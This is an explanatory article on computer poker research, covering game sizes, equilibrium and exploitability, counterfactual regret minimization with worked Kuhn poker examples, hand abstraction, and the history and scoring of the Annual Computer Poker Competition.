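# Computer poker strength from the limit hold'em solvers to Libratus and Pluribus

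## The games, the units and how strength is measured

Computer poker is the part of artificial intelligence research that builds programs to play poker, mainly Texas hold'em, the most popular form of the game. Poker attracts researchers because players can't see each other's cards, whereas chess and checkers players see the whole position. Each poker player has to work out what the opponent's bets imply while the opponent does the same.

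Between 2003 and 2019 poker programs went from losing to good players to beating professionals, first in a two-player game with fixed bet sizes, then in a two-player game with free bet sizes, and finally in a six-player game. Hidden cards slowed progress. *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2015) points out that the simplest of these games has fewer possible positions than checkers. Yet the first meaningful win over poker professionals came 17 years after the program Chinook first won a game against the world checkers champion.

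### A hand of Texas hold'em

A hand is one deal played to its end (many papers call this a "game"). In the two-player, or "heads-up", form, the dealer starts by putting in a forced bet called the small blind, and the opponent puts in the big blind, which is twice as large. Each player receives two private cards. Four rounds of betting follow: one before any public cards appear, then one each after the first three public cards (the flop), the fourth (the turn) and the fifth (the river).

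On each turn, a player can fold, call, or bet or raise. Folding gives up the hand and every chip already in the pot. Calling matches the opponent's bet, and the same move is named a check when there is no bet to match. If neither player folds by the end of the river, both show their cards, and the better five-card hand made from a player's two private cards and the five public cards wins the pot. The players then swap seats for the next hand.

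In heads-up (two-player) limit hold'em, the rules fix the size of every bet and allow at most four bets per round, counting the big blind as the first bet before the flop, so a player never has more than three options. In heads-up no-limit hold'em, a player may bet any whole number of chips from a minimum up to their remaining stack. The Annual Computer Poker Competition, a contest between programs that began in 2006, settled in 2010 on a big blind of 100 chips and a stack of 20,000 chips, or 200 big blinds. It resets both stacks after every hand, so each hand is an independent sample of the same game. Six-player no-limit hold'em also lets players choose their bet sizes, and each player plays for themselves.

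*Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games* (Johanson, 2013) gives exact counts of the game states and information sets in the heads-up games. A game state is the full situation, including both players' hidden cards. An information set is a group of states that the player to act cannot tell apart, because they differ only in hidden cards, and it is what researchers usually mean by a "decision point". In limit hold'em, a player on the river can see about 56.2 billion combinations of private and public cards, and 5,670 betting histories lead to a decision there. Multiplying the two gives 3.186 × 10¹⁴ information sets, and the three earlier rounds add less than one per cent to that total.

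| Heads-up game | Big blind | Stack | Information sets | Game states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | fixed bets | never runs out | 3.2 × 10¹⁴ | 3.2 × 10¹⁷ |
| No-limit, 2009 competition | 2 chips | 400 chips | 1.4 × 10⁴⁸ | 1.4 × 10⁵¹ |
| No-limit, competition from 2010 | 100 chips | 20,000 chips | 6.4 × 10¹⁶¹ | 6.3 × 10¹⁶⁴ |

Both no-limit games in the table are 200 big blinds deep, and a human player would hardly notice the difference between them, but dividing the same money into smaller chips makes one game 113 orders of magnitude larger. Johanson himself doubted that a program gains much by distinguishing a $101 bet from a $99 bet with a $20,000 stack. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017), a paper on the no-limit program of that name, compares the game's more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points with Go's roughly 10¹⁷⁰, which is at best a loose comparison of difficulty. The gap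 between limit and no-limit is still real, since even the coarser no-limit game is more than 10³³ times the size of limit.

### Strategies and equilibrium

A strategy assigns a probability to each available action at every information set. These probabilities depend on the information set rather than the full state of the game, because a player cannot act on cards they have not seen.

A best response to a fixed strategy is a counter-strategy that wins the most against it on average. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Nash (1951) proved that every finite game has at least one.

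In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other side's loss, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy and alternates seats cannot lose on average against any opponent. If the dealer's seat is worth *v* chips per hand when both players follow an equilibrium, the other seat is worth −*v*. An opponent cannot gain by departing from the equilibrium, so the equilibrium player averages at least *v* in the dealer's seat and at least −*v* in the other. With equal numbers of hands in each seat, the overall average is at least zero, although the equilibrium player can still lose a session through bad cards.

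This argument holds only for two players. With three, one opponent can make a move that shifts money from the equilibrium player to the other opponent. In a three-player version of a toy poker game, one player can shift winnings between the other two without leaving equilibrium. Six-player hold'em therefore lacks the guarantee that most of the heads-up work relied on.

Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of the two-player guarantee. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues define it in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*. For a single seat, it is the value of the game in that seat minus what the strategy earns there against its best response. For a player who alternates seats, they average over both, and the game's value cancels out. An equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero.

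### A worked example in three cards

In *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950), the mathematician Kuhn reduced poker to a game small enough to solve completely. The deck has three cards, say a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts in one chip and draws one card. The first player checks or bets one chip. After a bet, the second player calls or folds. After a check, the second player can check or bet. If both check, the higher card wins. If the second player bets, the first player calls or folds.

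The second player has a single equilibrium strategy. The player always bets or calls with the king. With the jack, the player folds to a bet but bluffs one time in three after a check. With the queen, the player checks after a check and calls a bet one time in three.

The second player bluffs with a third of the jacks because that makes calling and folding equally good for a first player who holds the queen, has checked and now faces a bet. Folding loses one chip. Calling wins two chips from a jack and loses two to a king. At this bluffing rate, a bet is three times as likely to mean a king as a jack, so calling earns ¼ × 2 − ¾ × 2 = −1, the same as folding. If the second player bluffed more often, the first player should always call, and if less often, always fold. Similarly, the second player calls with the queen one time in three so that the first player earns the same by bluffing with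 the jack as by checking it.

A cautious second player might bet or call only with the king. One best response is for the first player to bet the jack as a bluff, check the queen and fold to a bet, and check the king with the intention of calling.

| First player's card | Second player's card | What happens | First player's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | Queen | bet, fold | +1 |
| Jack | King | bet, call | −2 |
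| Queen | Jack | check, check | +1 |
| Queen | King | check, bet, fold | −1 |
| King | Jack | check, check | +1 |
| King | Queen | check, check | +1 |

The six deals are equally likely and their results sum to +1 for the opponent, so the cautious player loses an average of 1/6 of a chip per hand. Equilibrium play from the same seat would win 1/18. The cautious strategy's exploitability in that seat is the difference, 1/18 + 1/6 = 2/9 of a chip per hand. If the same player followed an equilibrium in the other seat, exploitability averaged over both seats would be half that, 1/9.

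The cautious player's problem is predictability more than caution. With the obviously bad options removed, Kuhn's payoff table leaves the second player four non-random plans, which combine always or never bluffing with the jack and always or never calling with the queen. Each plan loses at least 1/6 of a chip per hand to its best response. But a player who never uses the plan that always bluffs and always calls, and picks among the other three at random with equal probability, wins 1/18 of a chip per hand even against a best response. A good poker strategy has to randomise, because an opponent who knows what a bet means can always profit from it.

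An equilibrium strategy is safe, but it can win less than a strategy aimed at an opponent's mistakes, as the same table shows. The first player has eight sensible plans, and all of them lose exactly 1/18 of a chip per hand on average against the equilibrium strategy, even those that a different opponent could exploit. One of the eight always bets the jack, and checks and then calls with the queen or the king. A second player who never bluffed and always called with the queen would win an average of half a chip per hand against that plan, nine times what the equilibrium strategy wins.

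### Abstraction

Kuhn's game has 12 information sets, but hold'em was far too large for the methods of the 2000s, so researchers solved a smaller game instead. An abstraction is a reduced version of the game that treats similar private hands as the same hand, allows only a few bet sizes (such as half the pot, the whole pot or all the chips), or both. A program computes a near-equilibrium for the reduced game before play. During play, it looks up the group its cards belong to and maps any bet missing from the reduced game to a similar one that is included. For the competition's no-limit game, this meant reducing some 10¹⁶⁰ situations to about 10¹⁴, by the estimate of Moravčík and colleagues. However, an equilibrium of the reduced game is not an equilibrium of the real one, and researchers cannot tell from the reduced game alone how large the difference is.

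### The unit, and the problem of luck

Researchers state results in thousandths of a big blind per hand, or mbb/g, which makes matches at different stakes comparable. Poker players tend to count big blinds per hundred hands, and one big blind per hundred hands equals 10 mbb/g. A player who folds every hand loses 1,000 as the big blind and 500 as the small blind, or 750 mbb/g on average, so any strategy that loses more than this does worse than always folding. Moravčík and colleagues give a rule of thumb that a professional should aim to win at least 50 mbb/g from opponents. That is less than the advantage of position in heads-up limit, where perfect play wins between 87.7 and 89.7 mbb/g from the dealer's seat, according to Bowling and colleagues. Every serious match therefore alternates seats.

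A solid professional edge, about 50 mbb/g, is small compared with luck. The result of a single hand of heads-up limit has a standard deviation of around 5 big blinds, or 5,000 mbb, so the 95% margin of error on the average over *n* hands is 1.96 × 5,000 / √*n*. Reducing that margin to 50 mbb/g takes about 38,000 hands, and halving it again takes four times as many. Someone playing 200 hands an hour for 12 hours a day would need 16 days to play 38,000 hands, which would only just be enough to distinguish that edge from zero.

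Results vary more in no-limit, because pots can grow much larger. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016), a paper on a statistical correction for luck, recorded a standard deviation of about 26 chips per hand, or 13 big blinds, with stacks only half as deep as the competition's. With that standard deviation, the same 50 mbb/g precision takes roughly 260,000 hands, or 108 of those 12-hour days. A 2015 match between a program and four professionals lasted 80,000 hands, which would leave a margin of error of about 90 mbb/g either way.

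One way to reduce the effect of luck is to play a duplicate match. Two programs play a series of hands, the organisers clear both programs' memories, and the programs play the same cards again with the seats exchanged. Because each program has then held both sides' cards, much of the luck of the deal cancels in the total. People would remember the cards, so a human duplicate match needs a team of two, who play the same hands from opposite seats, each against a copy of the program.

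Duplicate play removes only some of the luck. The players' own random choices, such as a bluff that runs into a strong hand, do not cancel, and two runs of the same deal diverge as soon as somebody acts differently. In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) combined duplicate matches with averaging over all the hands a program could have held. Together, the two techniques narrowed the margins of error by only about 20%, which means roughly a third fewer hands are needed for the same precision.

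The duplicate method is unwieldy at a six-player table because a full version needs 720 players per team, one for every possible seating order. The International Federation of Poker once ran a reduced version for human players, with six per team. Playing 72 hands at each of six tables took 432 pre-shuffled decks, and when someone turned over a card too early at one table, that hand had to be removed from the results at all six.

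### Three yardsticks

Researchers have measured poker programs by playing them against each other, playing them against people, and calculating their exploitability, and these methods can lead to very different conclusions about a program's strength.

Matches between programs are easy to run, and organisers can play as many hands as they need for a statistically reliable result. But Lisý and Bowling point out that the results measure only relative strength and can depend on details of the tournament's design, such as a cap on how much a winner may count from a weak opponent. Program A may beat B, and B beat C, while C beats A. All the programs in a field may also share a weakness that none of them is built to exploit. In the 2010 limit competition, one version of the program Hyperborean lost to the top-ranked Rockhopper by only 3 mbb/g. Johanson and colleagues later calculated that Hyperborean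 was exploitable for 135 mbb/g and Rockhopper for 300.

Most outsiders want to know whether a program can beat people, but luck is a bigger problem in these matches than in any others, because human hands are slow and expensive to collect. The no-limit program Libratus played four professionals for 20 days, from morning to evening, with a $200,000 prize pool. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026) cites that match to argue for better statistical corrections. The result also depends on which professionals play, how much they stand to gain by concentrating, and whether they have enough time to find and exploit the program's habits.

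Exploitability doesn't depend on luck or the choice of opponent, but it measures a worst case that a program may never face. Hyperborean's exploitability of 135 mbb/g is more than two and a half times the win rate a professional aims for, yet Johanson and colleagues thought it unlikely that an opponent could win at that rate without access to the program's complete strategy. Low exploitability is also a poor guide to how much a program wins from weak players, as the three-card game showed.

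Researchers have been able to compute exploitability exactly for heads-up limit hold'em since 2011, but the no-limit game is too large for that calculation. For no-limit, Lisý and Bowling propose the local best response, a simple opponent that knows the program's strategy and looks one action ahead. Its winnings are a lower bound on the program's exploitability. Large winnings therefore prove that the program is weak, but a program that loses nothing to this opponent may still be exploitable by others.

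## How counterfactual regret minimization works

Researchers can solve Kuhn's three-card game from a payoff table with a row for each of the first player's complete plans and a column for each of the second's. A linear program, which maximises a sum under linear constraints, finds the best mixture of rows. But the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of information sets. Leduc hold'em, a research game with six cards, two betting rounds and 288 information sets, already has more than 10⁸⁶ plans, according to Bowling and colleagues. Until 2007, researchers usually solved larger games with a different, more compact kind of linear program. Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which improves two strategies by playing them against each other, then replaced it.

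### Linear programming and its limits

The sequence form, which Romanovskii introduced in 1962 and Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel developed further in the 1990s, avoids listing complete plans. It gives each sequence of a player's own actions a weight equal to the product of the probabilities of those actions. Suppose the first player in Kuhn's game checks the queen with probability 0.8 and then calls a bet half the time. The sequence "check" has weight 0.8, and "check, then call" has weight 0.4. The weights have to be consistent, so those of "check, then call" and "check, then fold" must add up to 0.8, the weight of "check".

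The first player's expected result is then

Σ *c*(*z*) · *x*(*z*) · *y*(*z*) · *u*(*z*)

where the sum runs over every possible ending *z*, *c* is the probability of the cards, *x* and *y* are the two players' sequence weights, and *u* is the number of chips the first player wins. For any fixed *y*, this is a linear function of *x*, so a linear program can find the *x* with the best worst-case result. The number of weights grows in proportion to the game tree instead of exponentially.

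Billings, Burch and colleagues applied this method to heads-up limit hold'em in *Approximating Game-Theoretic Optimal Strategies for Full-scale Poker* (2003). Each of their linear programs covered only about 10⁷ game states. They allowed three bets per round instead of four, which hardly changed the resulting play, though a limit of two changed it radically. They solved only three of the four betting rounds at a time. A "preflop model" covered the first three rounds and replaced the river with the average result over all 44 possible last cards. "Postflop models" started at the flop and ran to the end of the hand.

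These models replaced cards with groups of similar hands, which researchers call buckets. Each player had six or seven buckets per round. Most buckets grouped hands by strength, but one held weak hands that could become very strong, such as four cards to a flush. Most of the bluffs in the solutions came from this bucket. The models represented a new public card as a table of probabilities for moving from one pair of buckets to another.

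Joining the preflop and postflop models was harder, because a model that starts at the flop needs an estimate of which hands each player is likely to hold, and that depends on the betting before the flop. The program PsOpti1 treated all hands as equally likely. It used four postflop solutions, one for each possible pot size, and took its preflop play from Alex Selby's solution of a one-round version of hold'em. PsOpti2 used a preflop model to estimate both players' hands after each of the seven betting sequences that lead to a flop. It lost to PsOpti1 by 90 mbb/g, although these estimates should have made it the better program. Billings and colleagues later found programming errors in PsOpti2 and suspected that its preflop buckets were also flawed.

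Any competent player could easily beat the programs that came before PsOpti1. PsOpti1 lost only 48 mbb/g over about 7,000 hands to Gautam Rao, one of the most successful online players of the time, although a match that long has a margin of error of around 120 mbb/g. Billings, a poker master, won 228 mbb/g from it over 2,872 hands. Billings and colleagues thought an expert who understood the program's design could perhaps keep winning 200 mbb/g.

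Linear programming also solved one larger research game exactly. In Rhode Island hold'em, each player has a single private card, and the flop and the turn are one public card each. In 2005, Gilpin and Sandholm used an automated method to merge equivalent situations, such as those that differ only in the names of the suits. They then solved the resulting game, which had 3.94 × 10⁶ information sets, as a linear program. Limit hold'em has 1.38 × 10¹³ information sets after the same kind of simplification, or 3.5 million times as many.

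Memory requirements stopped this line of work. In *A New Algorithm for Generating Equilibria in Massive Zero-Sum Games*, Zinkevich, Bowling and Burch (2007) give the requirements for a small four-round version of limit hold'em with five buckets per round. Each player can have 5⁴ = 625 sequences of buckets, and a complete strategy takes about 17 megabytes. But the linear program has to represent the game itself, including every pairing of the two players' sequences, which takes 625 times as much space, or almost 11 gigabytes. The PsOpti programs had used at most two gigabytes. The calculation was also numerically unstable because it multiplied probabilities from four rounds.

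Solving fewer rounds saved memory but led to weak play. One of the PsOpti programs used a fixed strategy in the first round, and both people and other programs learned to exploit it. A program by Gilpin and Sandholm solved the first two rounds as if both players would only call afterwards, then used a separate solution for the later rounds. The poor fit between the two solutions was a significant weakness.

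Zinkevich, Bowling and Burch got around the memory limit with an algorithm that stored strategies instead of the game. It built a list of strategies, computing each as the best response to a mixture of those already listed. After 298 iterations it produced S2298, the first near-equilibrium for a four-round version of limit hold'em. S2298 was within about 10 mbb/g of optimal in its own reduced game, but a best response that distinguished ten buckets per round instead of five could win 65 mbb/g from it.

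### Regret at each information set

CFR appeared later the same year, from the same research group at the University of Alberta. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, built it on regret, which is how much more a player would have won by using the best single strategy all along. If a player uses strategies *s*₁, *s*₂, … against an opponent's *o*₁, *o*₂, …, the average regret after *T* iterations is

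*R* = (1/*T*) · max over *s* of Σₜ [*u*(*s*, *o*ₜ) − *u*(*s*ₜ, *o*ₜ)]

where *u* is the player's expected winnings. The opponent's strategies stay as they were, and the player gets to pick one replacement *s* in hindsight.

Tracking this regret for every possible *s* would bring back the exponential list of plans. CFR tracks a separate regret for each action at each information set. To do that, it needs a value for taking action *a* at information set *I* in iteration *t*:

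*v*ₜ(*I*, *a*) = Σ *q*ₜ(*h*) · *w*ₜ(*h*, *a*)

The sum runs over the game states *h* in *I*, which differ only in the hidden cards. The factor *w*ₜ(*h*, *a*) is the player's expected winnings from taking action *a* in state *h* if both sides follow their current strategies afterwards. The weight *q*ₜ(*h*) is the probability that the cards and the opponent's actions lead to *h*, assuming the player always chooses the actions that lead there.

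That assumption is why *v* is called a counterfactual value. Suppose a player's current strategy always bets with a king. If the algorithm weighted situations by the player's own actions, every situation that follows a check with a king would have a weight of zero, and the algorithm would never improve the play there. It might then never arrive at the good plan of checking the king and calling a bet.

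The value of the information set under the current strategy σₜ is the average over its actions, *v*ₜ(*I*) = Σₐ σₜ(*I*, *a*) · *v*ₜ(*I*, *a*). The regret for an action is how much better it would have done than this average:

*R*ₜ(*I*, *a*) = (1/*t*) · Σₖ [*v*ₖ(*I*, *a*) − *v*ₖ(*I*)], summed over iterations *k* = 1 to *t*

A rule called regret matching turns these numbers into the next strategy. Write *R*⁺ for the regret if it is positive, and zero otherwise. Then

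σₜ₊₁(*I*, *a*) = *R*ₜ⁺(*I*, *a*) / Σ_b *R*ₜ⁺(*I*, *b*)

If three actions have regrets of 3, 1 and −2, their probabilities in the next iteration are 75%, 25% and zero. If no action has a positive regret, they all get the same probability. Only the proportions matter, so a program can store running totals and skip the division by *t*.

One iteration of CFR therefore goes as follows:

1. At every information set, compute the current strategy from the stored regrets.
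2. Go through the game tree, keeping track of how likely the cards and each player's actions are to lead to each state.
3. Work back from the endings to get the counterfactual value of every action.
4. Add each action's new regret to its running total.
5. Add the current strategy to a second running total, for the average strategy.

The program starts with all regrets at zero, so its first strategy chooses every action with equal probability. After *T* iterations, it returns the average strategy:

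σ̄(*I*, *a*) = Σₜ πₜ(*I*) · σₜ(*I*, *a*) / Σₜ πₜ(*I*)

Here πₜ(*I*) is the probability that the player's own actions lead to *I* in iteration *t*. The weights make the average equivalent to picking one of the *T* strategies at random before each hand and following it to the end. For example, one strategy might reach a situation 90% of the time and always fold there, while another reaches it 10% of the time and never folds. A player who picks between them at random will fold in 90% of the hands that reach it, while an unweighted average would fold in only half.

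### One update in Kuhn poker

Suppose the first player in Kuhn's game holds the jack. Under the current strategy, this player bets half the time and checks half the time, folding if the opponent then bets. The opponent bets or calls only with the king. The opponent holds either the queen or the king, and each deal has a probability of 1/6.

| Opponent's card | Result of betting | Result of checking |
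|---|---|---|
| Queen | opponent folds, +1 | both check, −1 |
| King | opponent calls, −2 | opponent bets, player folds, −1 |

The counterfactual value of betting is 1/6 × 1 + 1/6 × (−2) = −1/6. The value of checking is 1/6 × (−1) + 1/6 × (−1) = −1/3. The current strategy bets and checks equally often, so its value is −1/4. Betting has a regret of −1/6 + 1/4 = +1/12, and checking has a regret of −1/3 + 1/4 = −1/12. Only betting has positive regret, so the next strategy always bets the jack.

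Always bluffing works well against an opponent who folds every queen, but poorly in general. Suppose the opponent's next strategy also calls with the queen. Betting the jack now loses two chips in both deals and is worth −2/3, while checking is still worth −1/3. The current strategy always bets, so the new regrets are zero for betting and +1/3 for checking. Adding these to the earlier regrets gives totals of 1/12 for betting and 3/12 for checking, so the third strategy bets the jack a quarter of the time.

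The strategies can keep swinging like this for many iterations, which is why CFR returns their average. After these three, the average strategy bets the jack 7/12 of the time. Every equilibrium of Kuhn's game bets it at most one time in three, so the average still has some way to go. (Bowling and colleagues found that a later variant, CFR+, could in practice do without the averaging.)

### From small regrets to an equilibrium

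The central result of the CFR paper is that a player's overall regret is never larger than the sum of the positive regrets at that player's information sets. The proof works backwards from the end of the game. At a player's last decision in a hand, only the choice of action can be improved, so the regret there is the whole regret. One decision earlier, a better plan can gain by choosing a different action now and by playing better later. The regret at this information set limits the first gain, and the regrets already counted at later sets limit the second. The same argument applies at each earlier decision, back to the first. It relies on players remembering their own earlier actions and cards, so that two different actions never lead to the same later information set and no regret is counted twice.

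Regret matching makes each of these regrets shrink. If Δ is the difference between the largest and smallest possible payoff, *N* the player's number of information sets and *A* the largest number of actions at any of them, then

*R* ≤ Δ · *N* · √*A* / √*T*

The upper bound on average regret shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of iterations, so halving the bound takes four times as many iterations.

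The last step is to show that low regret leads to equilibrium. Suppose the first player won an average of *w* per iteration, so the second player won −*w*, and both have an average regret of at most ε. No strategy of the first player could have averaged more than *w* + ε against the opponent's sequence of strategies. Playing against that sequence is the same, on average, as playing against the opponent's average strategy, so no strategy wins more than *w* + ε against that average strategy. By the same reasoning, the first player's average strategy wins at least *w* − ε whatever the opponent does. The two limits are 2ε apart, so neither player can gain more than 2ε by changing strategy. Exploitability, which averages over the two seats, is at most ε.

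This argument works only if one player's winnings are the other's losses. Suppose two players each choose A or B. They win 2 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. If they alternate between both choosing A and both choosing B, they win an average of 1.5. Neither has any regret, because the better fixed choice, always A, would have averaged only 1. But their average strategies choose A and B with equal probability, independently of each other. Against an opponent playing that way, the average strategy wins only 0.75 on average and always choosing A wins 1, so the average strategies are not an equilibrium even though neither player has regret.

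Adding a third player who makes no decisions and pays out all the winnings turns the same example into a three-player zero-sum game. CFR can still run in such games, but low regret implies only a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is weaker than a Nash equilibrium. It allows the players' choices to depend on each other, as they do when the first two players alternate. Farina (2023) developed learning methods for coarse correlated equilibria.

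Even for two players, some methods have better theoretical guarantees than CFR, which needs on the order of 1/ε² iterations to bring the error down to ε. First-order methods, which use the slope of a smoothed version of the same optimisation problem, need about 1/ε iterations and a similar amount of memory, according to *Sparsified Linear Programming for Zero-Sum Equilibrium Finding*. Researchers still mostly chose variants of CFR. Kroer, Farina and Sandholm called this a puzzling gap between theory and practice in *Solving Large Sequential Games with the Excessive Gap Technique*. They noted that first-order methods are complicated to implement for these games and that researchers had tried them only on small and medium-sized ones. CFR needs little more than additions and multiplications at each information set.

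### Memory and sampling

CFR stores two numbers for each action at each information set, the total regret and the total for the average strategy. Its memory therefore grows linearly with the number of information sets, and it can work through the game tree without storing it. The largest game in the 2007 paper had 57.3 million information sets, with at most three actions at each. At four bytes per number, the totals fit into less than 1.4 gigabytes. A linear program for the same game would have had to pair 10,000 bucket sequences with another 10,000. That is 256 times as many pairs as in the five-bucket game that already needed almost 11 gigabytes, so it would have taken nearly 3 terabytes. (Some later programs replaced the stored table with neural networks.)

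Running time was still a problem because a full iteration visits every state in the game. In each iteration, Zinkevich and colleagues' program therefore randomly drew one sequence of buckets for each player, according to their probabilities, and updated only the parts of the tree that those buckets could reach. In the largest game, each iteration covered 18,496 of the 1.65 trillion states and 6,378 information sets. One processor core could do about 750 of these iterations per second. At the same number of states per second, a single full pass through the tree would have taken about 33 hours.

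A random deal gives a noisy estimate of each regret, but the errors cancel over many iterations. The algorithm needs more iterations than it would with full passes, but each one takes so much less computation that the total time falls. After 200 million iterations, the program had visited each game state fewer than 2.5 times on average, yet its strategy was already exploitable for less than 13 mbb/g within the reduced game. So few visits were enough because many states share an information set, and the program had updated the average information set about 22,000 times.

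Drawing the cards at random is one form of Monte Carlo CFR, a family of algorithms that sample part of the tree in each iteration. Others also draw the opponent's actions at random, or follow one path from the first decision to the end of the hand. A program that samples actions has to correct for how often it picks them. If it explores a path with probability 1/10, it multiplies the result by ten so that the estimate is still right on average. Sampling less of the tree makes each iteration faster but the estimates noisier. *Stochastic Regret Minimization in Extensive-Form Games* (2020) treated Monte Carlo CFR as a special case of a more general method and proved stronger guarantees on how quickly it converges.

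### Grouping hands for limit hold'em

Limit hold'em was still too large for CFR in 2007, so Zinkevich and colleagues kept its full betting rules and grouped the cards. Hand strength is the probability of winning given the cards a player has seen, with a tie counting as half a win. Grouping by this measure alone can put together hands that call for different play. One hand might still have a 50% chance of winning after all the public cards are out, while another, such as a flush draw, might by then be certain to win half the time and certain to lose the other half. The second hand is more useful because its owner will know by the end whether to bet or fold.

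Researchers sorted hands by the expected square of their final strength. A hand that always ends with strength 0.5 scores 0.5² = 0.25, while one that is equally likely to end at 1 or 0 scores ½ × 1² + ½ × 0² = 0.5. The score equals the square of the hand's average strength plus the variance of its final strength, so when two hands have the same average, the one with the more variable final strength scores higher.

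They first divided all private hands into ten equal buckets by this score. After the flop, turn and river, they divided each bucket into ten again using the new scores. By the river, a player's cards in the reduced game are a sequence of four numbers from 1 to 10, which gives 10⁴ = 10,000 possibilities. The sequence preserves some of the hand's history, so a hand that was strong from the start stays separate from one that became strong on the last card. The bucketing cut the number of information sets by a factor of more than five million, to 5.73 × 10⁷.

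The researchers also solved versions with five, six and eight buckets per round. The last column of the table gives each strategy's exploitability within its own reduced game.

| Buckets per round | Game states | Iterations | Computing time | Exploitability (mbb/g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.45 billion | 100 million | 33 hours | 3.4 |
| 6 | 27.7 billion | 200 million | 75 hours | 3.1 |
| 8 | 276 billion | 750 million | 261 hours | 2.7 |
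| 10 | 1,646 billion | 2,000 million | 326 hours on four processors | 2.2 |

The five-bucket game was about as large as the games the best earlier methods took many days to solve. The number of iterations needed for a given accuracy grew only in proportion to the number of information sets, and the time per iteration hardly changed.

CFR did far better here than its general bound guarantees. In limit hold'em a player can lose at most 24 big blinds in a hand, so Δ is 48. With some 29 million information sets per player and two billion full iterations, the formula allows an average regret of more than 50,000 big blinds per hand, so the bound guarantees nothing in this case. The researchers also proved a tighter bound for poker that doesn't depend on how finely the cards are grouped.

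The 2.2 mbb/g result means that CFR had almost solved the reduced game, but it doesn't limit how much the strategy could lose in real hold'em. Nobody could compute exploitability in the full game in 2007, so Zinkevich and colleagues tested their programs in matches instead. When they played their own programs against each other, the one with more buckets always won. The ten-bucket program beat the five-, six- and eight-bucket programs by 20, 14 and 6 mbb/g in duplicate matches, with a margin of error of about 2. It also beat S2298 by 36 mbb/g and PsOpti4, a descendant of the 2003 programs, by 55, with a margin of error of about 20 in the PsOpti4 match.

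The five-bucket program beat S2298, which also used five buckets per round, by 17 mbb/g. The new way of scoring hands may explain part of the margin, but S2298 also had a lower limit on bets, so the match can't separate the two effects.

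## The Annual Computer Poker Competition and the Polaris matches

Researchers who test a new program only against their group's older ones can't tell how it compares with other people's. In July 2006, the University of Alberta hosted an open contest for poker programs at the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) conference. It grew into the Annual Computer Poker Competition, where researchers and hobbyists compared their programs for the next decade. In 2007 and 2008, Alberta also played its program Polaris against professional players.

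### The growth and decline of the competition

Five teams entered the 2006 competition, which included only heads-up limit hold'em. In *The 2006 AAAI Computer Poker Competition*, Littman and Zinkevich list the programs as Alberta's Hyperborean, Carnegie Mellon University's GS2, Monash University's Monash BPP, Teppo Salonen's BluffBot and Morten Lynge's Teddy. Alberta's team had little time to prepare, so it built Hyperborean by combining two PsOpti programs. GS2 needed about a minute to compute its strategies, so the organisers added a slower event for it, with 12,000 hands between each pair of programs instead of 40,000. Hyperborean won every match in both events.

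The organisers added heads-up no-limit hold'em in 2007. The 2008 competition had 19 programs from six countries and included a six-player limit event, according to the *2008 Poker Bot Competition Summary*. By 2010, three-player limit had replaced the six-player game, and three-player Kuhn poker followed.

Alberta dominated the early years, winning 26 of 45 events between 2006 and 2014 and finishing second or third in 17 more (Johanson 2016, *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies*). Its methods also spread, and 13 of the 18 top-three programs in 2013 used CFR and card groupings derived from Alberta's.

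Hobbyists could still win, as a member of the Alberta team described in IEEE Spectrum's *Champions Declared in AI Poker Tournament*. Alberta computed its 2012 strategies on supercomputers, while the hobbyist Eric Jackson built Slumbot on low-end machines and kept its data on disk because he had too little memory. The computation took four months, but the disk space let Slumbot distinguish many more hands than its rivals, and it won both heads-up limit events.

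The programs had to run on the organisers' hardware, which in later years meant servers rented from Amazon. Kevin Waugh, who chaired the competition, warned entrants in *Call for Participlation* (2015) that many desktop computers were more powerful. These limits affected how strong an entry could be. The strategy of Carnegie Mellon's Tartanian8 took up 16 terabytes, but the 2016 competition allowed only 200 gigabytes. In *Baby Tartanian8* (2016), Brown and Sandholm explain how they made a smaller version that fitted. After the first betting round, it always took the same action in a given situation instead of choosing at random, so it didn't need to store probabilities. As the three-card game showed, an opponent who knows about such predictability can exploit it.

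The limit events declined first. Johanson writes that the contest had become so close by 2014 that the organisers dropped one of the two heads-up limit events. There was no full competition in 2015 because of a permanent change to AAAI's schedule. In his call for the 2016 competition, Waugh wrote that the steering committee thought the limit events had stagnated and no longer served their scientific goals. The limit events would run that year only if at least six teams signed up.

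The no-limit competition continued, but money was short. Waugh had planned the 2017 competition for January and published its no-limit results in November, in *2017 No-limit Hold'em results available*. He apologised for the delay and explained that running the event within budget had taken a lot of work. The last discussion on the competition's forum dates from December 2018. No one announced an end to the competition in any of the forum's 22 threads, so it is unclear why it stopped, although the budget problems probably contributed.

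### Total bankroll and instant run-off

Most events used one of two scoring rules. Under total bankroll, the winner is the program with the highest average winnings against the whole field. Under instant run-off, the organisers remove the program with the lowest average and recalculate the others' averages without the hands they played against it. They repeat this until one program is left.

The 2008 no-limit event used the run-off and had four entrants. Carnegie Mellon's Tartanian2 started with the highest average because it won more than twice as much from the University of Ballarat's program as anyone else did. Ballarat's program had the lowest average and went out first. Tartanian2 went out next because it had lost to both remaining programs, BluffBot 3.0 and Hyperborean. Hyperborean had beaten BluffBot, so it won the event even though its original average was only the third highest.

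In 2010, the two rules produced four different winners in the two heads-up games, as these results from the University of Alberta (2010) show.

| Game | Scoring rule | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | Total bankroll | PULPO | Hyperborean | Sartre |
| Limit | Run-off | Rockhopper | GGValuta | Hyperborean |
| No-limit | Total bankroll | Tartanian4 | PokerBotSLO | Hyperborean |
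| No-limit | Run-off | Hyperborean | SartreNL | Tartanian4 |

Hyperborean and Tartanian4 swapped first and third place in no-limit. The scoring rule may not be the only reason, because teams could enter a different version of their program under each rule. Alberta adjusted its total-bankroll entries to take more money from weak players, according to another IEEE Spectrum article.

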